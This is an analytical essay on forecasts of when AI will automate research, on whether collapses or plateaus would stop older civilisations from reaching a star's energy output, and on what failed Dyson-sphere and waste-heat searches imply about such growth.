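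### Forecasts of 2027 and 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. They expected progress to slow as growth in computing power and research staff slowed, unless AI began to speed up research.

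In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these estimates to a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even in their most aggressive forecast.

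They responded by using several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

| What the forecast extends | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing which research to do | July or September 2027 |
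| Extra speed-up in research for each point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that AI developers report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

Six forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. All six now expect such a system in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

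The methods give similar dates, but they are not independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic has disclosed about itself, and all extrapolate from developments of the past year or so. If something temporary caused the recent acceleration, all the dates would be too early.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that has run since 2024, gives a possible cause of that kind. It uses an index by Epoch AI that combines many tests of ability. On this index, OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have made the same change in training methods later, and AI's help with research may have little to do with the acceleration. If so, progress should continue steadily at the new rate, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect the rate to keep rising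 as AI does more of the research. Another year or two of data should distinguish the two explanations.

Before METR's November estimate, the same group had found a more basic difficulty with its earlier model, which extended METR's time horizons until AI could replace human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which time horizon that corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. Without knowing this, even a well-measured trend is of limited use for predicting the date. People also disagree about how much the growth rate of the horizons should itself rise as training improves, and different answers give very different dates.

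Other forecasters put the event later. Thomas Kwa's model from February 2026 predicts that AI will perform 99% of AI research in about 2032. METR's *Notes* describe the model as a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's, with only eight parameters. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which reports a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

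Comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because the dates refer to different achievements. Automating AI research is narrower than automating all work, which includes physical jobs. Asked whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Patel reports that neither man considers this a huge gap.

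The remaining dispute is largely about bottlenecks. Kokotajlo expects AIs that do research to speed up the creation of better AI researchers. Erdil has argued in earlier work that research also needs experiments, so an abundance of AI researchers would run short of computing power to test their ideas. However, Erdil does not expect the trend to stop soon. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

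## Whether collapses and plateaus matter over millions of years

Whether AI automates research in 2027 or 2040 matters a great deal to people alive today, but a thirteen-year delay would make no difference to what a civilisation a million years older than ours has achieved. Much longer interruptions would make little difference either. At 2% annual growth, such a civilisation would need only 1,550 of those million years for its energy use to match a star's output. A dark age of 1,000 years, more than twice as long as the Greeks went without writing, would use up a thousandth of its head start.

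Premise 3 therefore requires much less than the steady growth that Dyson and Kardashev projected. It fails only if growth ends permanently, or if collapses come so often that the civilisation never advances far enough between them.

### The technological completion conjecture

The technological completion conjecture gives a reason to expect that interruptions do not matter in the long run. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively ceases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that the order of research matters little, because a society that neglects a capability for centuries will still reach it, either by an indirect route or by learning so much in other fields that a tiny effort is enough.

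The conjecture suits the argument about older civilisations because it specifies no growth rate or date. Research can be slow, and it can presumably stop for a thousand years as long as it starts again.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people to reach, however long they tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though they continued other research. Someone could accept the conjecture and still expect research to end before it is complete.

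Capturing a star's light might well be a neglected technology. People learn to build on a large scale mostly by doing it, so a civilisation that never wanted a star's power might never learn how to collect it.

### Bostrom's four families of futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families:

- Extinction: humanity dies out, or changes into something else.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers again and again, without getting far beyond its earlier peaks.
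- Plateau: technology levels off, either near today's level or somewhat above it.
- Posthumanity: technology or economic growth changes the human condition radically.

Only posthumanity is compatible with the achievements the extrapolation predicts. Recurrent collapse or a plateau prevents those achievements while it lasts, but Bostrom expects both to become less likely the further ahead we look. Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only rise with time.

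Extinction weakens the argument far more if the risk recurs than if each civilisation faces it only once. Bostrom reports the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity has a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, but suspects that people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to write books about it. If every civilisation faced a 30% risk once, 70% would survive, which would hardly affect the argument. If the same risk returned every five centuries, 12% would survive for 3,000 years and practically none for a million. Bostrom thinks the risk might fall after the next few centuries, because by then people may have settled other planets and survived the invention of the most dangerous technologies.

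Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could go on indefinitely. Its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that foresaw it, yet never kill the whole species. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in lasting success, and that chance doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly, the pattern is certain to end. But he doesn't estimate how long that would take, and a pattern that lasted a billion years would be effectively permanent for a civilisation with a million-year head start.

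### Whether survivors could rebuild

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) divide possible futures into a continuing status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. Like Bostrom, they think the status quo is unlikely to last, if only because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. But they think industry, once lost in a collapse, might well never return, whereas Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never be able to rebuild from.

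Some researchers expect farming to return after a collapse, because survivors would have crops and livestock improved over thousands of years, and libraries full of instructions. Estimates of the smallest population that could last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000, so a few surviving towns might be enough. But industrial farming has damaged soils and used up much of the accessible phosphorus, an essential fertiliser.

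The climate might also delay farming. Farming began in the present warm period, about 10,000 years ago, although people with similar mental abilities had lived through earlier warm periods. From this, Baum and colleagues roughly estimate that one warm period in three is suitable for farming. Warm periods come about every 100,000 years, so a million years contains about ten. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one was suitable would be 98%. The survivors would have to last that long as hunter-gatherers, but our species has already lived that way for most of its history.

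It is more doubtful that industry would return after a collapse, because it arose only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome had advanced farming, large trading networks and learned elites, but did not industrialise. Historians explain the British case by expensive labour and cheap energy, by the Enlightenment and British institutions, or by both. If it took all of these together, survivors might wait a long time for them to coincide again. However, Baum and colleagues point out that industry may have spread too fast for anyone else to invent it independently, so the single case doesn't show that such invention is rare.

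The coal, oil and metal ores that are easiest to extract would also be gone, but survivors could use wind and water power and salvage refined metal from the ruins of cities. Baum and colleagues tentatively expect each new civilisation to be smaller than the last, mainly for lack of fossil fuels, but warn that nobody can be confident about this. They also tentatively estimate that industry, once lost, has about an even chance of returning.

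The same shortage could affect any planet where the first industrial civilisation burned the easily extracted fuel. New coal takes millions of years to form, so a head start of a billion years would be long enough to replace it, but a head start of a million years would not.

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, suggests that technology may arise again on a planet after a technological species goes extinct. After complex life appears, a planet like the Earth might stay habitable for a billion years or more, long enough for technology to arise independently several times, perhaps dozens. The Earth's history gives little support to the higher number, since more than 500 million years of animal life have produced technology like ours only once.

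### A model of repeated collapse

A simple model can illustrate, though not estimate, how often collapses would have to happen to defeat the argument. Suppose that a civilisation needs 3,000 unbroken years of growth for its power use to match a star's output, roughly the time that Dyson and Kardashev allowed. Suppose also that collapses happen at random, at a constant rate of h a year, and that each one sends the civilisation back to the start.

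1. The chance of 3,000 years without a collapse is p = e^(−3000h).
2. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, so the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p, which equals e^(3000h) − 1.
3. Collapses arrive at a rate of h a year, so the average wait, including the successful attempt, is (e^(3000h) − 1)/h years.

With one collapse per 1,000 years, 3000h is 3 and e³ is 20.1, so the civilisation fails 19 times on average and waits about 19,000 years. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, prove the equivalent formula for a process that moves in separate steps. They show that when success is rare, the wait approximately follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of success within t years is about 1 − e^(−t/W), where W is the average wait.

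The last column of the table adds a 1% chance that each collapse is final. A civilisation then succeeds with probability p / (p + 0.01(1 − p)).

| Average time between collapses | Average wait | Chance of success within a million years | Chance of ever succeeding if 1% of collapses are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 years | 7,000 years | almost 100% | 97% |
| 1,000 years | 19,000 years | almost 100% | 84% |
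| 500 years | 200,000 years | 99% | 20% |
| 300 years | 6.6 million years | 14% | 0.5% |
| 200 years | 650 million years | 0.15% | 0.003% |

The average wait rises steeply with the rate of collapse because the rate is in the exponent. If civilisation recovers from every collapse, the average wait exceeds a million years only if collapses come more often than about once every 380 years. Humanity's 270 years of industry are too short a record to show whether they do.

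Faster growth greatly shortens the wait, because a civilisation needs a shorter run. At 2% a year the run is 1,550 years, and the wait with one collapse per 200 years falls from 650 million years to about 460,000.

A small chance that a collapse is final matters more than a long delay. At one collapse per 500 years, a civilisation would go through about 400 collapses before it succeeded. If each had a 1% chance of being final, only about one civilisation in five would succeed. If half of all collapses were final, as Baum and colleagues' tentative estimate for industry suggests, only 0.5% would. The claim that a typical older civilisation has reached a star's output would then be false. But among 300 such civilisations, if their fates were independent, the chance that at least one had reached it would still be 77%.

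### Partial losses and changing risks

The model's harshest assumption is that each collapse destroys everything. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) explains that computer engineers distinguish tasks that have to restart from scratch after a failure from tasks that save their work at checkpoints. Libraries, domesticated crops and surviving machines act as checkpoints because they preserve some of a civilisation's progress through a collapse.

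In the worst case in the table, power use grows by 1% a year and a collapse comes every 200 years on average. Growth multiplies power use by 7.3 in 200 years. If each collapse leaves a fifth of that, the civilisation still gains a factor of about 1.5 per cycle and reaches the Sun's output after some 16,000 years instead of 650 million. If each collapse leaves only a tenth, power use falls on average. Long-run growth therefore depends on whether a collapse leaves more than about a seventh of the civilisation's power use.

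Another paper titled *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates partial losses in the ten scenarios for the next thousand years. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year while resources run down. A civilisation collapses when its resources are gone or a random disaster happens, and some of its technology and resources survive. Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in all 200 of their runs. Civilisations were active for between 38% and 100% of the thousand years.

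These results depend heavily on the inputs, which Blanco and colleagues describe as consistent assumptions, not observations. The two scenarios that never collapse could not have done so, because they include no resource depletion or random disasters. The share of technology that survives a collapse had a negligible effect on the results, but only because the simulation counts a civilisation as active whenever it has resources left, however primitive it is. That share could still determine whether a civilisation ever reaches a star's energy output. The simulation is more useful as a warning about depleted resources. In the Living with the Land scenario, the first period of growth lasts about 240 years, but each recovery restores only a tenth of the original resources, which run out after about 24 years.

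The constant rate of collapse is also questionable. If Bostrom is right that the danger is greatest in the next few centuries, a civilisation might need only 500 safe years before colonies on other planets protected it. Even with one collapse per 200 years, it would complete such a stretch after an average of about 2,200 years. The danger could also rise with technology, since people can do more damage with nuclear weapons than with swords. Early success would then be weak evidence of later safety, and the model would be too optimistic.

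Collapse rates probably also differ between civilisations, which helps the argument. Suppose that half of them collapse once in 2,000 years on average and half once in 200. About 11% succeed at the first attempt, nearly all from the safer half. If every civilisation had the average of the two rates, the share would be 0.03%.

### Corbet's ceiling on technology

A plateau defeats the argument only if it lasts about as long as the older civilisation's head start. Bostrom considers three possible causes of such a plateau and doubts them all. He sees nothing in physics that forbids technology far beyond ours. If people could divide the work into feasible steps, difficulty would only delay progress, so to cause a plateau it would have to block every route to radical change. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the means of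 enforcing it might themselves transform society.

Bostrom also argues that a halt near today's level would break long-standing trends, and he extends world economic growth to 2100 to show by how much. This argument can't support premise 3, because it assumes continued growth.

Corbet thinks the laws of nature do set a ceiling, far below Type II. He reasons from a principle he calls "radical mundanity", which is to prefer the least extraordinary explanation that physics allows. Other civilisations may be much more advanced than ours, but he expects no further leaps as large as the harnessing of electricity. For example, physicists still don't know what dark matter is, but he sees no clear way to use the answer to build anything. On this view, if civilisations usually last much longer than our industrial age has so far, nearly all of them are now on the plateau.

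Corbet's evidence for a limit is the apparent slowing of science, Moore's law and supercomputers, and the fall in American energy use per person, all from the past few decades. He concedes that the slowdown may be temporary, but replies that technology would eventually reach a fundamental limit. That is probably true, but it doesn't help locate the limit. A century-long pause followed by a million years of progress would look the same today as a permanent limit.

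Technology can plateau for a long time. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years. But they had no writing or organised research, and their descendants eventually made better tools.

Other writers see acceleration in the same recent decades. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) models AI-driven technology that doubles about every five years, and concludes that civilisations may advance beyond our ability to detect them within about a century. Corbet expects AI to change the virtual world far more than the physical one, and rapid progress in AI does not refute this view.

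A ceiling on discovery would not by itself rule out a Dyson sphere. Satellites already run on sunlight, and a Dyson sphere could be a swarm of similar machines in enormous numbers around a star. Building it would take automated factories and a great deal of time, but no new physics. Corbet also argues that nobody may need so much power. That may be right, but a habit shared by all civilisations is a weaker objection than a physical limit that applies to them all.

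### Burnout and chosen stability

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose that growth itself can cause collapse, so any fast-growing civilisation could be affected. They start from a 2007 study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues.

1. Wages, patents, crime and some other features of cities grow faster than population N, in proportion to N^β with β around 1.2. A city with twice the people has about 2.3 times the patents.
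2. If a city's resources grow this way, its population follows dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N. Here Y₀ sets the supply of resources, R is what it takes to maintain one person and E is what it takes to add one.
3. When β is above 1, a city with enough resources to grow follows a hyperbolic curve, as in von Foerster and colleagues' projection for the world.
4. Real cities run out of resources before the curve reaches infinity, unless an innovation restarts it. The time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so with β at 1.2 a population 32 times larger has half as long.

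Wong and Bartlett conjecture that the internet is turning the world into one giant city. Crises would then come faster and faster, until one arrived before people could innovate to avoid it. They call the resulting collapse "asymptotic burnout".

In the alternative, "homeostatic awakening", people understand where growth is leading and choose stability and well-being instead. They have to realise this early enough to work out how to change course before the burnout. Wong and Bartlett cite small precedents, such as the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the cut in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. In both outcomes a civilisation stops growing long before it controls a galaxy.

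Burnout comes close to meeting Bostrom's conditions for recurrent collapse. Growth itself causes it, so every growing civilisation is subject to it, and Wong and Bartlett expect some people to survive and perhaps rebuild cities.

Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that the idea is true, and the best available data count against it. Their equation requires population growth to speed up, but the world's growth rate has fallen since 1963, even as telephones and computers connected people more than ever. They allow that a civilisation might reach stability by accident, and falling birth rates could be an example. In that case, a civilisation could avoid burnout without anyone foreseeing it.

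They also say that with β between 1 and 2 a civilisation could in theory go on for ever if it met every crisis with an innovation, because the intervals add up to an unlimited total. That is true if each cycle adds about the same number of people. If each cycle doubled the population, the intervals would add up to a finite total for any β above 1, and growth would have to end by a fixed date. So even if β is known exactly, the theory doesn't determine how long growth can last.

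Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object to treating a whole civilisation as a city. They argue that a civilisation need not behave like its cities, and that the pattern varies among cities. In India, β for crime is about 0.87, so larger cities have less crime per person. They add that Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, which Wong and Bartlett cite as collapses, were local cases whose successors took over their resources and knowledge.

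Jackson and Criado-Perez also expect cities and countries to learn from others that reach a crisis first, as governments did during the Covid-19 pandemic. This reply works while the world has many separate societies at different stages, but it is weaker against Wong and Bartlett's scenario of a single global city, which would have no others to learn from. Still, Jackson and Criado-Perez need only a small chance that some civilisations keep growing, and the burnout theory doesn't rule that out.

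Chosen stability is hard to maintain over long periods because a civilisation has to keep choosing it. If each stable civilisation had only a 0.1% chance per century of returning to growth, about one in 22,000 would stay stable for a million years. The others would grow again, and unless burnout or something else stopped them every time, some would eventually reach the extrapolated level.

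## What the absence of visible civilisations says about growth

A civilisation that uses a star's energy output must release that energy as waste heat, and astronomers have looked for such heat since the 1980s. They have found no confirmed case, so at least one of the argument's premises is false: some civilisations are far older than ours (premise 1), their technology grows as ours has (2), nothing ends the growth early (3), physics allows it (4), and we would see the result (5). How strongly the lack of detections counts against growth depends on how many stars and galaxies the searches covered and how much heat they could have missed.

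### Searches among nearby stars

A complete Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would hide the star and glow in the infrared at about 300 K. Dust has much the same effect around young and dying stars, so most of the work in a search is ruling it out.

Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, searched data from IRAS, a satellite that scanned 96% of the sky in 1983 and recorded 250,000 infrared sources. About 11,000 of them had usable spectra. Carrigan kept sources with temperatures between 100 and 600 K, removed those with chemical signs of dust, and compared the rest with the smooth spectrum of an ideal radiator. Sixteen remained, and only three fitted well. The best fit, at 376 K, could be a Dyson sphere about 140 light years away or a red giant about 6,400 light years away, hidden by its own dust. An astronomical database lists it as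 a dusty star.

The search could detect complete Dyson spheres as bright as the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a region with a million Sun-like stars. If all sixteen candidates are natural, fewer than about three Sun-like stars in a million have such a sphere, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be only 5%. The Galaxy has roughly ten billion Sun-like stars, so this limit still allows up to about 30,000 such spheres.

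Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, looks for partial Dyson spheres, which a civilisation might build to capture some of its star's light. In 2022 it analysed more than 100 million stars and found that, in the best case, at most about one in 100,000 could have one. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues then examined five million stars within about 1,000 light years one by one.

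1. They kept the 320,000 stars that the infrared satellite WISE had detected at wavelengths of both 12 and 22 micrometres.
2. They compared each star's brightness, from visible light to infrared, with 220,745 models of stars with Dyson spheres. About 11,000 stars matched a model.
3. They removed young stars, stars in dusty clouds and stars with weak infrared signals, which left 368.
4. They looked at the images. In 328 cases the star's light was blended with that of another object, and 33 more had other faults.

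The seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, were all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found nothing unusual about the stars and no sign that they were young enough to have so much dust. Other astronomers suspected that the infrared light came from something behind the stars.

| Candidate | What later observations found |
|---|---|
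| A | A radio source 4.9 arcseconds away, probably a background galaxy |
| B | A radio source 0.4 arcseconds away, and other signs of a background object |
| C | An infrared object 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | No obvious background object |
| G | A radio galaxy 5 arcseconds away |

*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported the radio sources near candidates A, B and G. Sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) showed that the source near G is a galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) added the evidence on C but found no obvious contaminant at D, E or F.

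Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. A Dyson sphere at the temperature of these candidates would be so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even to this telescope. Instead, the telescope resolved a separate object beside each star, and spectra showed that both objects are galaxies billions of light years away. At 15 micrometres, the star contributes only about 2% of the light from D. The archival check had found nothing at D, E or F, so its result for F is weak evidence that F is different.

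Suazo and colleagues mistakenly expected few stars to line up with background galaxies. They estimated a chance of about one in 80,000 that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star, but applied it only to stars that WISE had detected in the infrared. WISE can detect a star because of the infrared light from a galaxy behind it, so they should have applied the estimate to all five million stars, which gives about 60 coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since other checks would catch many of them, but think that faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

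Even if all seven candidates turn out to be something else, other stars among the five million could have Dyson spheres. WISE did not detect most of the stars at both wavelengths, so it could have missed a partial sphere around a faint star, and some of the rejected blends could contain one.

### Searches among other galaxies

Other galaxies provide a better test of whether civilisations keep expanding. Wright and colleagues argue that a galaxy should be either empty of spacefaring civilisations or full of them, because filling one takes little time compared with its age. They show this with deliberately slow ships, which fly at 30 kilometres a second, about as fast as the Earth orbits the Sun, and travel at most 33 light years. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years. Stars drift past one another at speeds similar to the ships', which keeps bringing new stars within range and spreads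 the colonies through the galaxy. The colonies fill it within 100 million to a billion years.

Each galaxy is a nearly independent trial. Other galaxies are also a less biased sample than our own, which had to be empty enough for humans to evolve.

Wright and colleagues' survey, Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies, used WISE data, which Centauri Dreams' *G-HAT* (2015) describes as some 100 million entries. According to Centauri Dreams' *Another Search for Kardashev Type III* (2015), the team examined 100,000 galaxies and picked out 93 for further study. Wright and colleagues found no galaxy that turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light, and only 50 that could be turning more than half. As a group, the 93 galaxies emit about as much radio energy as ordinary dusty galaxies of the same infrared brightness, so dust probably produces their heat too. In 1999 James Annis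 checked 163 galaxies and found none missing three quarters of its starlight.

The survey could detect only civilisations that use a large share of a galaxy's light. If a million stars in a galaxy had complete Dyson spheres, they would turn about one part in 100,000 of its starlight into heat, and ordinary dust would mask the signal. The survey is therefore evidence against Type III civilisations, but a galaxy could contain many Type II civilisations without the survey detecting them.

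It would also miss a civilisation that released its heat at a very low temperature. A machine that takes in heat at one temperature and releases it at a lower one can turn at most 1 − T(low)/T(high) of that heat into work. For sunlight at 5,800 K, the limit is 95% if the machine releases heat at 300 K and 99.95% at 3 K, just above the temperature of empty space. This small gain requires a radiating surface 100 million times larger. Computing would gain more, since the minimum energy it needs falls in proportion to the temperature.

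Lacki's *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) calls a galaxy enclosed in this way a "blackbox" and looks for such galaxies in a catalogue of microwave sources from the Planck satellite. It finds none among the 100-gigahertz sources, which excludes blackboxes as luminous as the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light years. The search covered about three million galaxies.

By the reasoning used for Carrigan's search, fewer than three galaxies in 100,000 have a warm civilisation that uses nearly all of its galaxy's starlight, and fewer than one in a million is a blackbox. Growth on that scale is therefore very rare. The searches can't show whether this is because growth usually stops or because civilisations seldom arise.

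### The probability of silence

If k older civilisations exist in our Galaxy and each independently has a chance q of becoming visible to us, the chance that we see none is (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 1%, that chance is about 0.004% for 1,000 civilisations and 90% for ten.

When q is small, the formula is close to e^(−kq), so only the product of k and q matters. Silence is as unlikely with 100,000 civilisations that each have a 0.01% chance of becoming visible as with 1,000 that each have a 1% chance. Silence therefore limits the product, but we can't infer from it which factor is small.

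For example, suppose that k, the number of other civilisations, is equally likely to be 1,000 or zero, and that q, the chance that each becomes visible, is independently equally likely to be 1% or zero. Seeing no civilisations practically rules out the case where k is 1,000 and q is 1%, and leaves the other three cases equally likely. The probability that nobody else exists therefore rises from one half to two thirds, and so does the probability that civilisations never become visible.

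The chance q is the chance that a civilisation reaches the projected level, multiplied by the chance that our searches would then have found it. The second chance is tiny for a civilisation that encloses only its own star, because Carrigan's million stars are about one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's Sun-like stars. If 1,000 older civilisations had each enclosed one Sun-like star and gone no further, q would be 0.01%, and we would still have a 90% chance of seeing nothing. If each had gone on to enclose 10,000 such stars scattered through the Galaxy, q would be 63%, and we would almost certainly have seen something. The searches so far are therefore evidence against civilisations that spread widely and build Dyson spheres as they go, but hardly any evidence against growth up to the output of a single star.

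The formula also assumes that each civilisation's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose we give a 10% chance to some common cause that stops every civilisation from becoming visible, and otherwise each has a 1% chance of becoming visible. If we knew that 1,000 civilisations existed, seeing none of them would raise the probability of the common cause from 10% to 99.96%, but if we knew that only ten existed, it would rise to 11%.

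Our uncertainty about k is enough to make it unsurprising that we see no other civilisations. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). In their example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Someone who sets every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, expects 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars and concludes that an empty Galaxy is practically impossible. Someone who draws each factor at random from its range gets the same average of 100, because a few very crowded outcomes keep it high, but finds the Galaxy empty about 21% of the time.

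Using ranges they consider realistic, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy between 53% and 99.6%. Much of this depends on how rare they assume the origin of life could be, which nobody can measure from one planet. If they are right, the absence of visible civilisations gives little reason to doubt that growth continues. But it doesn't support continued growth either, because if we are alone, the Galaxy has no other civilisations whose growth could serve as evidence.

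### Nobody else exists

Hart and Tipler denied premise 1, as Kurzweil later did. Hart calculated that explorers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, whose colonies sent out explorers in turn, would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. He rejected explanations based on alien habits because habits can change. For example, the inhabitants of a planet orbiting the star Vega might have had no interest in space in 600,000 BC but could well have acquired one by 599,000 BC.

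Wright and colleagues defend most of Hart's argument but see one major weakness. Hart assumed that at least one group of visitors to the solar system would have stayed, and they find it less far-fetched that the few who came all moved on. They also point out that his reasoning applies to every other galaxy. If spreading is as easy as Hart thought, each galaxy that ever produced a spacefaring species should now be full. The surveys have found no full galaxies, so anyone who accepts Hart's argument must conclude either that such species arise in far fewer than one galaxy in 10,000 or that they fill galaxies without using much energy.

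Any sign of another technological civilisation in the Milky Way, even an extinct one, would refute Hart's conclusion. Finding microbes on another planet would make technological life look less rare without refuting the conclusion.

### Fast growth cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum deny premise 3 for fast-growing civilisations in their "sustainability solution", so slow-growing civilisations and the survivors of collapses could still be found. They suggest looking for these civilisations' radio signals, which an automatic transmitter might keep sending after its builders had died, and for planets whose atmospheres show signs of life. They think the best place to look may be the solar system, where a probe one to ten metres across could have gone unnoticed. The probe might come from a slow-growing civilisation or from a "graveyard civilization", their term for one that filled the Galaxy and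 then collapsed.

Wright and colleagues reply that this solution has to explain three things: why fast growth must lead to collapse, why the collapse would also end settlement of new stars, and why this would happen to every species and every colony. They compare settling the Galaxy with the first human migrations out of Africa. Many tribes probably used up their local resources, but others kept moving, so the human population as a whole grew. Colonies around different stars would be even more separate than those tribes, because messages between them would take years and they would have no common economy whose collapse could ruin them all. A stable civilisation could also spread without population pressure. In the model with slow ships, it needs to launch only one ship every 10,000 years.

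This reply is strong against the claim that unsustainable growth would leave the Galaxy unsettled, but much weaker as a defence of growth in energy use. If people settled all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way and used as much power at each as humanity uses now, they would use about one part in 20 trillion of the Galaxy's starlight, too little for any survey of waste heat to detect. Wright and colleagues accept that galaxies might have low average energy use if only frugal civilisations last. So the sustainability solution can explain why we see no waste heat, but it does not by itself explain why nobody has settled here.

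The best evidence against the idea that growth soon reaches a limit would be a galaxy in which a civilisation had captured most of the starlight. Even light takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours, so the civilisation must have kept growing far beyond the few centuries or millennia in which most projections reach a limit. A single Dyson sphere would be weaker evidence, because its builders might be close to collapse.

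### Civilisations die young

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, also deny premise 3, and with it the existence of old civilisations that premise 1 requires. They estimate the number of civilisations alive at once as

N = H × f × L / S

where H is the number of habitable Earth-like planets, f the fraction that ever produce technology, L how long a civilisation lasts, and S how long a planet supports life. They take H as a million, S as five billion years and, most optimistically, f as 1. N is then L divided by 5,000 years, so if we are the only civilisation now, the typical lifetime is at most about 5,000 years.

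They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction, and it is loose. Across their range for H, from 100,000 to 10 million, the bound falls from 50,000 years to 500. If only 1% of habitable planets produce technology, the bound rises from 5,000 years to 500,000.

Silence doesn't show that we are alone. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilisations exploring the Galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to find each other. Radio signals need up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. They conclude that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist without ever noticing one another, and that only much longer lifetimes are hard to reconcile with the silence. The limit on lifetimes set by silence alone is therefore closer to 100,000 years.

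A civilisation whose energy use grew at 1% a year could match its star's output within 5,000 years. Short lives therefore explain why the Galaxy isn't full, but they don't imply that growth stops before Type II. Finding a group of nearby civilisations that had each lasted a million years would refute the idea that most die young, whereas a single one might be an exception.

### Civilisations become undetectable

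Michael Garrett keeps the premise of continued growth and denies premise 5. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, supposes that technology grows exponentially, and that we can detect a civilisation only while its level K lies between a minimum, below which its signals are too weak, and a maximum, above which it uses methods that we cannot recognise. The time it spends in this window is

τ = ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α

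where α is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Garrett takes the ratio of maximum to minimum as a million, which is 20 doublings. A civilisation whose technology doubles every century is therefore detectable for about 2,000 years. The window is 500 years if the doubling time is 25 years, 100 years if it is five, and 20 years if artificial intelligence brings it down to one.

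Garrett's main example is the Earth, where a small number of powerful radio and television transmitters dominated radio output for much of the twentieth century. Within 50 years billions of weak digital devices had largely replaced them, but most searches for alien signals still look for signals like those from the older transmitters. Garrett uses optimistic estimates to get a rate of one new civilisation in the Galaxy every century. At that rate, if each is detectable for 100 to 200 years, only one or two are detectable at any time.

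The ratio of a million is a guess, but a ratio of 10¹⁵ would make the window only two and a half times as long. The assumption that civilisations leave the window completely matters much more. It requires every colony and faction to abandon detectable technology, and Wright and colleagues object to assuming such uniform behaviour.

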